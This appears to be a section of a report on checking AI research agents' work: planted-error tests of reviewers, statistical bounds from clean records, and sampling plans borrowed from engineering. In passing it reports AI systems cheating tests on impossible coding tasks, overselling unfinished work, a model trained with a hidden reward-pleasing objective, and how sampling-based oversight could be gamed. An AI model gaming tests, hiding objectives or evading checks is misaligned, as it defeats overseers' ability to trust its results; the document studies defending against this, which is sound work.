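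For AI-written research, the closest test involved only eight people. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had their system write a paper about its own work on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then planted errors in the paper so that it misrepresented the code or the logs. Four reviewers had an hour with the paper and the code. Another four also had the full research records and an "audit agent" that could search them and answer questions. The first group found only one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 per person. The second group found an average of 3.5 per person.

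In the second group, 14 of the 33 reported problems matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the first group. These proportions are shares of the reported problems, whereas catch rates would be shares of the errors that Queen and colleagues planted. The unmatched reports could be false alarms or genuine mistakes by the agent.

The comparison also favours the audit agent because each planted error made the paper inconsistent with the records, and an agent that can search the records is well placed to notice that. It might do much worse with an experiment whose paper, code and logs are all consistent but whose design cannot support the conclusion. The second group also had extra records as well as the agent, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

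AI reviewers also do much better when they have a project's records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which AI auditors judged whether projects by AI research systems contained a given flaw, which half of them did. Working from the paper alone, the auditors were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). With the logs and code, they were right 81.5% of the time. A catch rate measured with full records and ample time will therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch when they normally just skim the paper.

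### Testing alignment researchers

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a 2025 proposal to test AI safety researchers by giving them faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the flaws. If the researchers miss fairly simple flaws, developers should not expect them to find complex ones, even when no AI is scheming. The author used the term "discernment gap" for the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-written safety research, but later wondered whether the term added much.

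The author also came to think that the proposed experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but didn't explain why in detail, and has stopped working on it seriously. Two safety researchers who heard an early pitch liked the question more than the design. One likely difficulty is that there are few experienced alignment researchers, so the test would have few participants. Another is that volunteers who expect a test may read more carefully than on an ordinary working day, although knowing about the study made no clear difference to the medical reviewers.

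Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version with two teams. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and the other tries to catch them with the help of agents. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each review process missed. Because the hidden errors are meant to fool reviewers, they are probably a harsh test of how well a review process catches honest mistakes.

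*Preparing for Automated Alignment* names an exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues as the most similar work so far. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where the model judged their preferences to be mistaken. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

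The exercise shows that skilled people can find a planted flaw in a model when they have good access and several days to focus on it. But they were investigating a model, whereas a research reviewer has to judge an argument already written up with its conclusion at the top. The teams also knew they were looking for something wrong. Even if finding the objective counts as catching an error, three successes out of four give a 95% interval of about 19% to 99% for the catch rate.

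### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work by planting artificial threats, a practice known as threat image projection. Real weapons and bombs are so rare in luggage that a screener could easily stop expecting them, so the screening software occasionally adds an X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of an ordinary bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message shows that the threat was artificial and whether she caught it. This gives the airport a running measure of each screener's catch rate and gives screeners regular practice and feedback.

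The evidence for doing this comes largely from laboratory experiments on rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. In later experiments, published in 2007, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. Rarity seemed mainly to make people less willing to report a target, so the bursts may increase false alarms as well as reduce misses. These experiments support the idea behind false threat images, but they don't show how much the images improve detection at a working checkpoint.

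A little evidence suggests that something similar happens when people review AI-written code. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If attention does fade that fast, planting one error a month would measure the catch rate but do little to raise it.

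Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built attention checks into a tool that suggests code to students. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These correlations do not show that the checks made anyone more attentive.

If planted errors keep reviewers alert, the measured catch rate will apply only while the planting continues. Suppose 2 of every 100 results contain a real error, and a developer plants errors in another 8. Reviewers then encounter errors in 10 of every 100 results instead of 2. If the developer measures a catch rate of 60% and then stops planting errors, the rate may fall without anyone noticing.

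### Keeping planted errors realistic, hidden and contained

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses to plant. The AI systems tested in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) generally found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Litvak's first set of errors was too basic to be useful for comparing AI systems, so he had to make later versions harder. He still doesn't know whether his errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each kind is.

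A developer can make planted errors more realistic by collecting mistakes that its own agents have made and inserting them into new work. The best candidates are mistakes that a reviewer missed and that were found later, because a test built from errors that reviewers caught will be too easy. The collection will still leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

Someone also has to check that each planted error is real and that it matters. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes one way to do this for machine-learning experiments. A reviewer compares the original design with a version containing a planted flaw and chooses the sounder one, without being told which is the original. She then learns what the flaw was and judges whether it was fair and consequential. If she prefers the flawed version or thinks the flaw is trivial, missing that flaw shouldn't count against anyone.

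Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. In a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), airport screeners rated about a third of a sample of false threat images as unrealistic in some way. Similarly, reviewers may recognise an error planted by editing a sentence in a paper if the sentence no longer matches the code. A better method is to plant the error in the experiment itself. For example, an agent could be told to let some test questions into the training data, run the experiment and write it up in the usual way, so that the paper, the code and the results all agree. This takes more work than editing a number, but it also tests whether reviewers can find a flaw in the design.

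Planting errors too often makes them easier for reviewers to guess, but planting them rarely makes the estimate slow. If agents produce 50 results a week and one in 20 contains a planted error, collecting 100 planted errors takes 40 weeks. The developer may have replaced the agent by then, and its successor may make different mistakes. Putting nine major errors into one paper, as Schroter and colleagues did, is quicker, but a reviewer who finds three of them will probably read the rest more suspiciously.

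Planted errors must also be kept out of the actual research. An airport screener's false weapon exists only on the screen, but other agents could build on a false research result within hours of its approval. The developer can guard against this by planting errors only in a copy made for the reviewer and blocking any other use of that copy. After the reviewer submits her decision, the system should tell her about the planted error and show her the original, which still needs its own review. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that none remain in a result before it goes into a safety assessment.

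Planting errors to test reviewers works only where somebody knows the right answer. A developer can plant a coding mistake, an unfair comparison or a missing control, but not a wrong judgement about whether a training method will keep a far more capable model honest, because experts don't agree on which judgements are wrong. Even if reviewers caught 80% of the planted coding and statistical errors, their catch rate for such judgements would still be unknown.

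## What a good track record shows

Suppose people have reviewed all 300 results an agent has produced and found no errors. This record puts a likely upper bound on the agent's error rate, but that bound depends as much on the reviewers as on the agent.

### The limit set by a clean record

Let *p* be the share of the agent's results that are wrong, *d* the reviewers' catch rate and *n* the number of results they have reviewed. An error enters the record only if a result is wrong and the reviewers notice, which has probability *pd*. If the results are independent, the probability that reviewers find nothing in *n* results is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

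The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *pd*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *pd* is small, ln(1 − *pd*) is very close to −*pd*. So *pd* is about 3 ÷ *n*, and

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

The 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is the rate above which reviewers would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero.

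For 300 clean results, the bound depends on the catch rate as follows:

| Catch rate | Upper bound on error rate | Errors in the next 1,000 results, at the bound | Errors that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 25 | 15 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 90 |

The 2.5% bound is only as reliable as the estimated catch rate. If the 40% estimate comes from a test with only 20 planted errors, the bound could range from about 1.6% to 5.3%.

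### Good work and lax review look alike

One agent might get 1% of its results wrong and have perfect reviewers, while another gets 10% wrong and has reviewers who catch a tenth of its errors. In both cases, reviewers would find one error per 100 results on average and have about a 5% chance of finding none in 300. Nobody could tell from these records which agent makes ten times as many mistakes.

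A record with some errors can therefore be better evidence than a clean one. If reviewers found three errors, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.8. With 300 results and reviewers who catch 90% of errors, the bound is then about 2.9%. A clean record of the same length from reviewers who catch 10% of errors gives a bound of 10%.

A clean record can be a reason to doubt the reviewers. Suppose a developer knows from other evidence that an agent gets about 2% of its results wrong. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its reviewers catch 40% of the errors and a 10% chance that they have stopped reading and catch none. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors would find none in 300 results only about 9% of the time. If the reviewers report no errors in 300 results, the probability that they have stopped reading therefore rises from 10% to about 55%. If the developer did not know the error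 rate, the clean record could also mean that the agent was very good, and the developer would need to plant errors and see whether the reviewers caught them to find out which explanation was right.

### Results that share a method

The formula treats each result as a separate trial, but research results often share code, data or measurement techniques. Suppose the 300 results come from ten independent methods, 30 from each, and any flaw in a method spoils all 30. The record then contains only ten trials. If reviewers would have caught every flaw, solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of flawed methods. If they catch only 40% of flawed methods, the bound is about 65%.

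Most cases are less extreme, because a shared method may cause some of the errors and not others. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results that share a method are no more likely than others to be wrong together, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. With *m* results per method, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For the same 300 results and perfect reviewers:

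| Correlation within a method | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly quadruples the bound. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a clean record, since such a record contains no errors that could cluster. The developer has to judge it from what the results have in common, or from the errors of similar agents. Some AI evaluations already allow for such clustering. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks and calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single cases.

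Giving the work to several different agents should help, but probably by less than you would expect from their number. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar idea in engineering, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. Experiments showed that this made the software more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen to agents that face the same hard research question.

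*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a longer clean record can even reduce confidence when engineers are not sure that their tests are independent. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time. If its results were independent, the chance of 1,000 correct ones in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. If they all depended on a single assumption, the chance would be 99%. A longer run is therefore stronger evidence that the results depend on one another, in which case they amount to very few trials. However, the paper found that a long run can't undermine confidence in this way if the system might have no faults at all, because having no faults would explain the run just as well.

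### Hard tasks and hidden errors

An agent's record usually combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose 280 of the 300 clean results answered questions that a test could settle, and 20 required judgements about how a stronger model would behave. If reviewers caught only 10% of wrong judgements, they would have a 12% chance of finding no errors even if all 20 were wrong. Although 300 clean results look impressive, the record therefore sets no upper limit on the agent's error rate for such judgements.

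Applying the whole record to the judgements requires assuming that the agent is about as accurate on hard tasks as on easy ones. There is some evidence against this. Bowkis and colleagues describe current models producing convincing but false proofs and overselling unfinished work, and note that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Cheating is not honest error, but the figure shows how differently a model can behave when it cannot do a task.

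Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their agents' success at reducing measurable misbehaviour may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A record of raising benchmark scores is good evidence about the next benchmark of the same kind, but it does little to show which benchmark a developer should use.

Training on reviewers' approval also makes the record less informative because it lowers their catch rate, which fell from 50% to about 9% in the earlier example. With 300 clean results, the old rate gives a bound of 2% and the new rate gives 11%, so a developer has to remeasure the catch rate after each round of training.

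### Failure-free operation in engineering

Engineers have faced this problem for decades with software whose failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that airliner systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

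If software runs for *t* hours in a test without failing, the probability that it will last another *s* hours is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). This assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test resembles real use, and that the engineers had no prior beliefs about how reliable the software was. After 1,000 hours without failure, they should therefore give even odds that the software will last another 1,000. For even odds on a billion hours, they would need to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

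For a research agent, we can count results instead of hours. After 300 correct results, someone with no other information could be 95% confident only that about the next 15 would also be correct. If reviewers miss errors, even that is too optimistic, because the record is then evidence only that they will find no errors in the next 15.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether to trust a new product because the method used to develop it had always worked before. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A developer whose alignment methods had worked for five generations of models would have a 6 in 7 chance of success with the sixth, or a 14% chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula's assumptions were probably optimistic, since a new product may differ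 from the old ones in important ways. But the formula also assumes even odds before the first attempt, which is too pessimistic if the developer has good independent reasons to expect its methods to work.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their best-known figure comes from the same formula as the bound for research agents. In the United States, there are about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that neither the cars nor the driving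 conditions change.

A large fleet can now cover such distances. Waymo's driverless taxis had travelled 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. This record does not by itself meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, which is about deaths and assumes that the cars stay the same throughout.

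Measuring the rate of frequent events takes far less driving than measuring the rate of rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap far too large to be chance. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about half a death on average, so a record of no deaths would prove very little. Similarly, a few hundred results can show whether an agent often makes coding mistakes, but not whether it makes a disastrous misjudgement once in every 10,000 results.

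Errors in research are also easier to overlook than a fatal crash. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a driving case that is harder to judge, in which a safety monitor can override a self-driving car. If the monitor lets the car continue, later data may show whether that was right. If it makes the car brake, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad assume that people label these outcomes correctly, an assumption that fails when reviewers miss errors.

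Salako and Muhammad also found that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to use them cautiously. Their example is a log of the monitor's failures that does not separate false alarms from missed dangers. A record of an agent's errors should make the same distinction, because reporting that a dangerous model is safe usually does more harm than reporting that a safe model is dangerous.

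### How much prior confidence adds

All these calculations give more favorable results if engineers have good reason to trust a system before it starts work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended a cautious statistical method to account for such reasons when assessing self-driving cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that the 275 million miles could fall to 69 million, but only if engineers were 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than the target.

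The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an engineer states how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is, then updates those beliefs as evidence comes in. She can rarely justify so much detail, and a convenient guess may produce a conclusion that the evidence does not support. In the conservative version, she states only the beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

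Bishop and colleagues analysed a system that might have no dangerous faults. Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that it has none, and it then runs for some time without a mishap. They can be at least 94% confident that it will run for another five times as long without one. The 94% figure assumes the worst case, in which a fault, if present, would have given the system about a 69% chance of surviving so far but only a 16% chance of surviving the longer period. A more serious fault would probably have shown up already, while a milder one would be less likely to cause a mishap later.

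The table shows how confident engineers must be at the start to end up 95% confident that there will be no mishap.

| Future operation, compared with mishap-free operation so far | Initial confidence needed that the system has no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

A good track record adds a lot of confidence about the near future but almost none about the distant future. To be 95% confident about a period 100 times as long as the record, engineers have to be about 95% confident before they start.

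Bishop and colleagues assume that each use of the system carries the same independent risk and that neither the system nor its use changes. A single mishap destroys all confidence that the system has no faults. They find it plausible that a simple device in a controlled environment has no dangerous faults, but not that the control software of a car that relies on machine learning has none. For complex systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is below some very low level. The method then never predicts a failure rate lower than that level, however long the record becomes.

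A research agent is one of the complex systems, since nobody expects it to be right every time. The zero-fault version might suit a small, fixed program that the agent uses, such as a script that calculates benchmark scores.

The confidence also lasts for less time when output is growing. If a fleet adds vehicles at a steady rate, it will drive another five times its past vehicle-hours in only about 1.45 times as long as it has existed. Research agents' output could grow faster than that. If it doubled every three months, the agents would take less than eight months to produce another five times as many results as in their whole history.

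### When a new model arrives

Strictly, a new model starts a new record. At 50 results a week and a catch rate of 40%, a developer needs 750 clean results, or 15 weeks, to bring the bound down to 1%. Bringing it down to 0.1% would take 7,500 clean results and almost three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the agent.

Under the safety standard IEC 61508, a track record counts only for an identical system in identical use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". Small changes can make a system far less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record should count for something. Salako and colleagues calculate how much it should count when engineers have evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, for instance because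 the only change was to repair a known fault. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so engineers have to say how confident they are that the new version is no worse.

Sometimes the old record adds only a little confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves to new conditions and its engineers are 90% confident that it will be at least as safe there. After 200 driving scenarios without failure in the new conditions, they are 84.4% confident that it meets its safety target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%. Further old scenarios add almost nothing, because they don't reduce the doubt about whether the old conditions are a fair guide to the new ones.

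A record of reviews measures the model's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers find half as many errors in a new model's work, the model may be making half as many, or it may be making the same number in forms that reviewers notice half as often. Developers of research agents will often have good reason to expect a new model to make fewer errors, but the old record can be useful evidence only if someone measures the catch rate again for the new model.

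### The case for trusting a record

People trust colleagues and instruments without checking everything they do. A researcher uses a statistics program without repeating its arithmetic, and accepts a colleague's measurements without visiting the laboratory. This is usually sensible, partly because she has evidence beyond a good track record. Someone has tested the instrument against a known standard, much as a developer can test reviewers with planted errors. Thousands of other people use the same program and would probably notice wrong answers. A research agent can earn trust in these ways too, but a new one has fewer users, and its mistakes may take longer to find.

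Refusing to trust any record would also take up a lot of researchers' time. If a full check takes 4 hours, checking another 1,000 results takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If 2.5% of the results contain errors and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, they would find 10, or one for every 400 hours of checking. That is a good use of scarce researchers' time if each error would otherwise end up in a safety assessment, but a poor one if most would only have spoiled a minor experiment. Human researchers make mistakes too, so a developer that rejected an agent's work might replace it with work that was slower to produce and no more accurate.

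A track record can also reveal mistakes in the theory behind a safety assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made in advance can be. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers have an argument that the risk of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission. They are 90% sure that the argument is sound, and think the risk could be 1 in 100 if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. He adds that people are right to be reassured about a system when it operates safely and without surprises under strict monitoring. Similarly, an agent's record can be evidence that its work isn't full of obvious mistakes, provided that reviewers were really looking for them.

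Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 uses, however good the evidence. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it had to have separate safety mechanisms as well. An AI developer could set a similar limit on how accurate it assumes any research agent to be, and require independent evidence for decisions that need greater accuracy.

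## Deciding how many results to check

A track record depends on people checking results, and research agents can produce far more than people can read. In an experiment on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues gave their agents at most two days for each failure, and the agents wrote 1,601 training methods. If each method took two hours to check, one person would need about 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks, to check them all.

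Agents are also much cheaper than reviewers. Chen and colleagues use rates of roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost about $9,600, not counting the computers that trained the models. Having reviewers check all the methods would cost about $480,000, fifty times as much.

Chen and colleagues ran further tests on only the leading methods, and fully checking the ten winners would take just 20 hours. Checking only the best methods is sensible for someone who wants one good method for each failure. It works less well when a safety assessment combines many results, because the results nobody checked also affect the assessment.

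### Choosing what to check

It makes sense to start with the results that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as a finding that goes straight into a safety assessment. But a result can become important after reviewers approve it. An agent might write a small script to score honesty, which nobody thinks is worth a full check, and six months later thirty studies depend on it. A team can partly guard against this by rechecking a result once a set number of studies rely on it.

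Reviewers can also look into whatever surprises them. This catches errors that produce surprising results but misses errors that produce expected ones. Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong. Five of the errors make a model look safer than it is, and five make it look more dangerous. A reviewer who expects the model to be safe investigates every alarming result and corrects the five that were false alarms. She has halved the number of errors, but the remaining five all make the model look safer than it is.

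An AI reviewer can read everything and flag what looks wrong. Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, and a person could check those in about 78 hours. But the flags don't show how much cheating the monitors missed. Suppose a person who would notice any cheating checked 100 of the other 1,562 runs at random and found none. Up to about 3% of the unflagged runs, or about 47, could still involve cheating, which is more than the monitors found.

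Random checks are an inefficient way to find errors. If reviewers check a random 10% of results, they have a 90% chance of missing a single disastrous error. But random checks let them estimate how common errors are among all the results, including kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. Results chosen for their importance or strangeness can't provide this estimate, because their error rate may differ from that of the rest. Random checks also test the other methods of choosing results. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in random checks that the AI reviewer did not flag, the team knows that it cannot rely on the flags.

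The random checks have to be as thorough as the others, because skimming a random sample would only show how many errors skimming finds. The sample also grows slowly. A team with time for ten checks a week might use two of them on random results, which would give it about 100 random checks in a year.

US rules require laboratories that examine cervical smears to re-examine at least 10% of the cases a technician judged negative. These must include some cases chosen at random and some from patients with a higher risk of cancer.

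### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have long had to decide how many products to inspect. In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge proposed a rule for goods coming off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the rule and its mathematics. Applied to research results, it works like this:

1. Check every result until *i* in a row are free of errors.
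2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the results, chosen at random.
3. When one of those turns out to be wrong, go back to checking every result.

Reviewers correct or replace any wrong result they find. A computer can choose which results to check by selecting each one with probability *f*, or by picking one at random from every group of ten. Taking every tenth result is simpler, but if ten agents submit results in turn, reviewers will check only one agent's work.

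Let *p* be the share of results that are wrong. If reviewers catch every error, a period of full checking lasts for *u* results on average, and a period of random checking lasts for *v*:

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

*v* = 1 ÷ (*fp*)

During random checking, reviewers check only *fv* of the results. The share they check overall is therefore

*F* = (*u* + *fv*) ÷ (*u* + *v*) = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

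and the share of results that are still wrong afterwards is *p*(1 − *F*).

Suppose *i* is 50, *f* is 10% and 2% of the agent's results are wrong. The chance that 50 results in a row are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Full checking lasts about 87 results on average, and random checking lasts 500, of which reviewers check 50. Reviewers check about 137 of every 587 results, or 23%. Any errors in the other 77% go uncorrected, so about 1.5% of all results remain wrong.

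Reviewers miss some errors, and they return to full checking only when they notice one. If they catch a fraction *d* of the errors in the results they check, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula for *F*. They also correct only the errors they catch, which leaves *p*(1 − *dF*) of the results wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time seems to be wrong 0.8% of the time. Full checking then lasts for about 62 results and random checking for 1,250. Reviewers check about 14% of the results, and 1.9% of all results remain wrong.

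Under this plan, worse reviewers have to check less, because the errors they miss look like good work. The effect grows as the agent gets worse:

| Results that are wrong | Checked, if reviewers catch every error | Left wrong | Checked, if reviewers catch 40% | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 46% | 8.2% |

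If reviewers catch every error in the results they check, at most about 2.2% of results stay wrong, because reviewers soon go back to checking everything when the agent makes more errors. This limit is the main attraction of Dodge's plan, but it disappears if reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in the results they check. At that catch rate, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 8.2% of results wrong after review, and even checking every result would leave 6% wrong.

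Requiring a longer clean run does little to fix this. Suppose 2% of an agent's results are wrong and reviewers have a 40% catch rate. If the team raised *i* from 50 to 126, reviewers would again check 23% of the results, but 1.8% would still be wrong. Keeping *i* at 50 and raising the catch rate to 80% would leave 1.7% wrong, and reviewers would check only 20%.

The formulas describe long-run averages. In simulations by Mayureesawan, they were very good approximations for production runs of at least 2,000 items. They are a rough guide for a team with a few hundred results.

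### When the error rate changes

Dodge's calculation assumes statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. A well-run production line may come close to this, but a research agent that debugs code one day and designs a test for deception the next does not.

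In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. According to Hryniewicz, that limit is (1/*f* − 1) ÷ (1/*f* + *i*), which is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, in the example. An agent would reach it only by getting everything right during full checking and everything wrong during random checking. Hryniewicz mentions that this worst case has been described as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and notes that critics consider it hardly realistic.

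An agent making honest errors has no reason to behave like the demon, but its managers could produce a milder version of the same pattern. They may start a new agent on simple tasks, see a long run without errors, and then check its results less while giving it harder tasks. Its error rate then rises just as its reviewers stop looking at most of its results.

Random checking is also slow to catch errors. If reviewers check one result in ten and catch every error they see, an average of nine wrong results get through before they find one. If they catch only 40% of the errors they see, the average is 24. These averages are the same whether the errors arrive over a week or a year, so if an agent suddenly gets much worse, that many wrong results can get through quickly.

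Later versions of the plan deal with some of these problems. In one, an inspector who finds a defect also inspects the rest of the group the item came from. A research team could do the same with the results it has approved unchecked since its last clean check, starting with those that share code or a method with the faulty one. Other versions lower the sampling rate in steps instead of dropping straight from 100% to 10%.

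In a stricter version, each error that reviewers find during full checking adds another *i* clean results to the number still required before full checking can end. If *i* is 50 and reviewers catch every error, an agent that is wrong more than 2% of the time would eventually stay under full checking permanently. This version may suit work where even a 2% error rate is too high, if the team has enough reviewers.

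### The switching rules of ISO 2859

Dodge's plan deals with items one at a time, while the international ISO 2859 standards deal with batches, which inspectors call lots. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. The standards set rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. The table combines SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* with a similar US military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989).

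| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | After a long good run; in the military version, ten lots pass with few defects and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails; in the military version, irregular production is also enough |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

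The newest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also rewards producers with consistently good quality by letting their customers skip inspecting some randomly chosen lots. ISO relies on the switching rules to protect the buyer when quality gets worse. A company that relaxed inspection after a good run but never tightened it again would lose that protection.

Several features of these rules would suit research. A producer needs a long run of good lots to earn reduced inspection but can lose it with a single bad one. The rules are set before the results come in, so a tired reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a disappointing week justifies more work. After five failures, the buyer stops accepting lots until the producer has corrected the cause. A developer whose agents keep making mistakes should likewise fix the agents before asking its reviewers to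 work harder.

The standards also keep records separate. ISO applies its rules to one producer using one production process, and the Department of Defense applies the switching rules independently to each class of defect. For research, a lot might be one week's results from one model on one kind of task. Fifty clean coding results would then lead to lighter checks on coding, but not on judgements about how a future model will behave.

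Other features of sampling plans fit research less well. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's plan as a method for "belt" production, in which an inspector can classify each item as defective or not, but a research result can have correct measurements and a wrong conclusion. The Department of Defense says its plans can cover data, records and administrative procedures as well as physical products, but it expects each lot to contain items of a single type made under essentially the same conditions.

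Errors in research can also spread to later studies, whereas a faulty bolt usually doesn't make the next one faulty. The military plans apply only where the acceptable share of defective items is 0.01% or higher. Where one mistake could invalidate a safety assessment, a team should check the result every time, however good the agent's record is.

### What should restore full checking

Dodge's plan returns to full checking only after a reviewer finds an error. A research team also needs triggers that don't depend on noticing errors, because the agent may have become worse in ways its reviewers can't see.

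The clearest reason to return to full checking is a new model, since reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors. A team should do this even if it gives the old model's record some weight. It should also return to full checking after a substantial change to the agent's training or tools.

When the AI starts a new kind of task, reviewers should return to checking every result, but only for that kind of task. A reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to decide that a new task resembles work she already trusts. The team can avoid that temptation by listing its kinds of tasks in advance and treating anything outside the list as new. The list could separate claims that a test can settle from those that depend on expert judgement.

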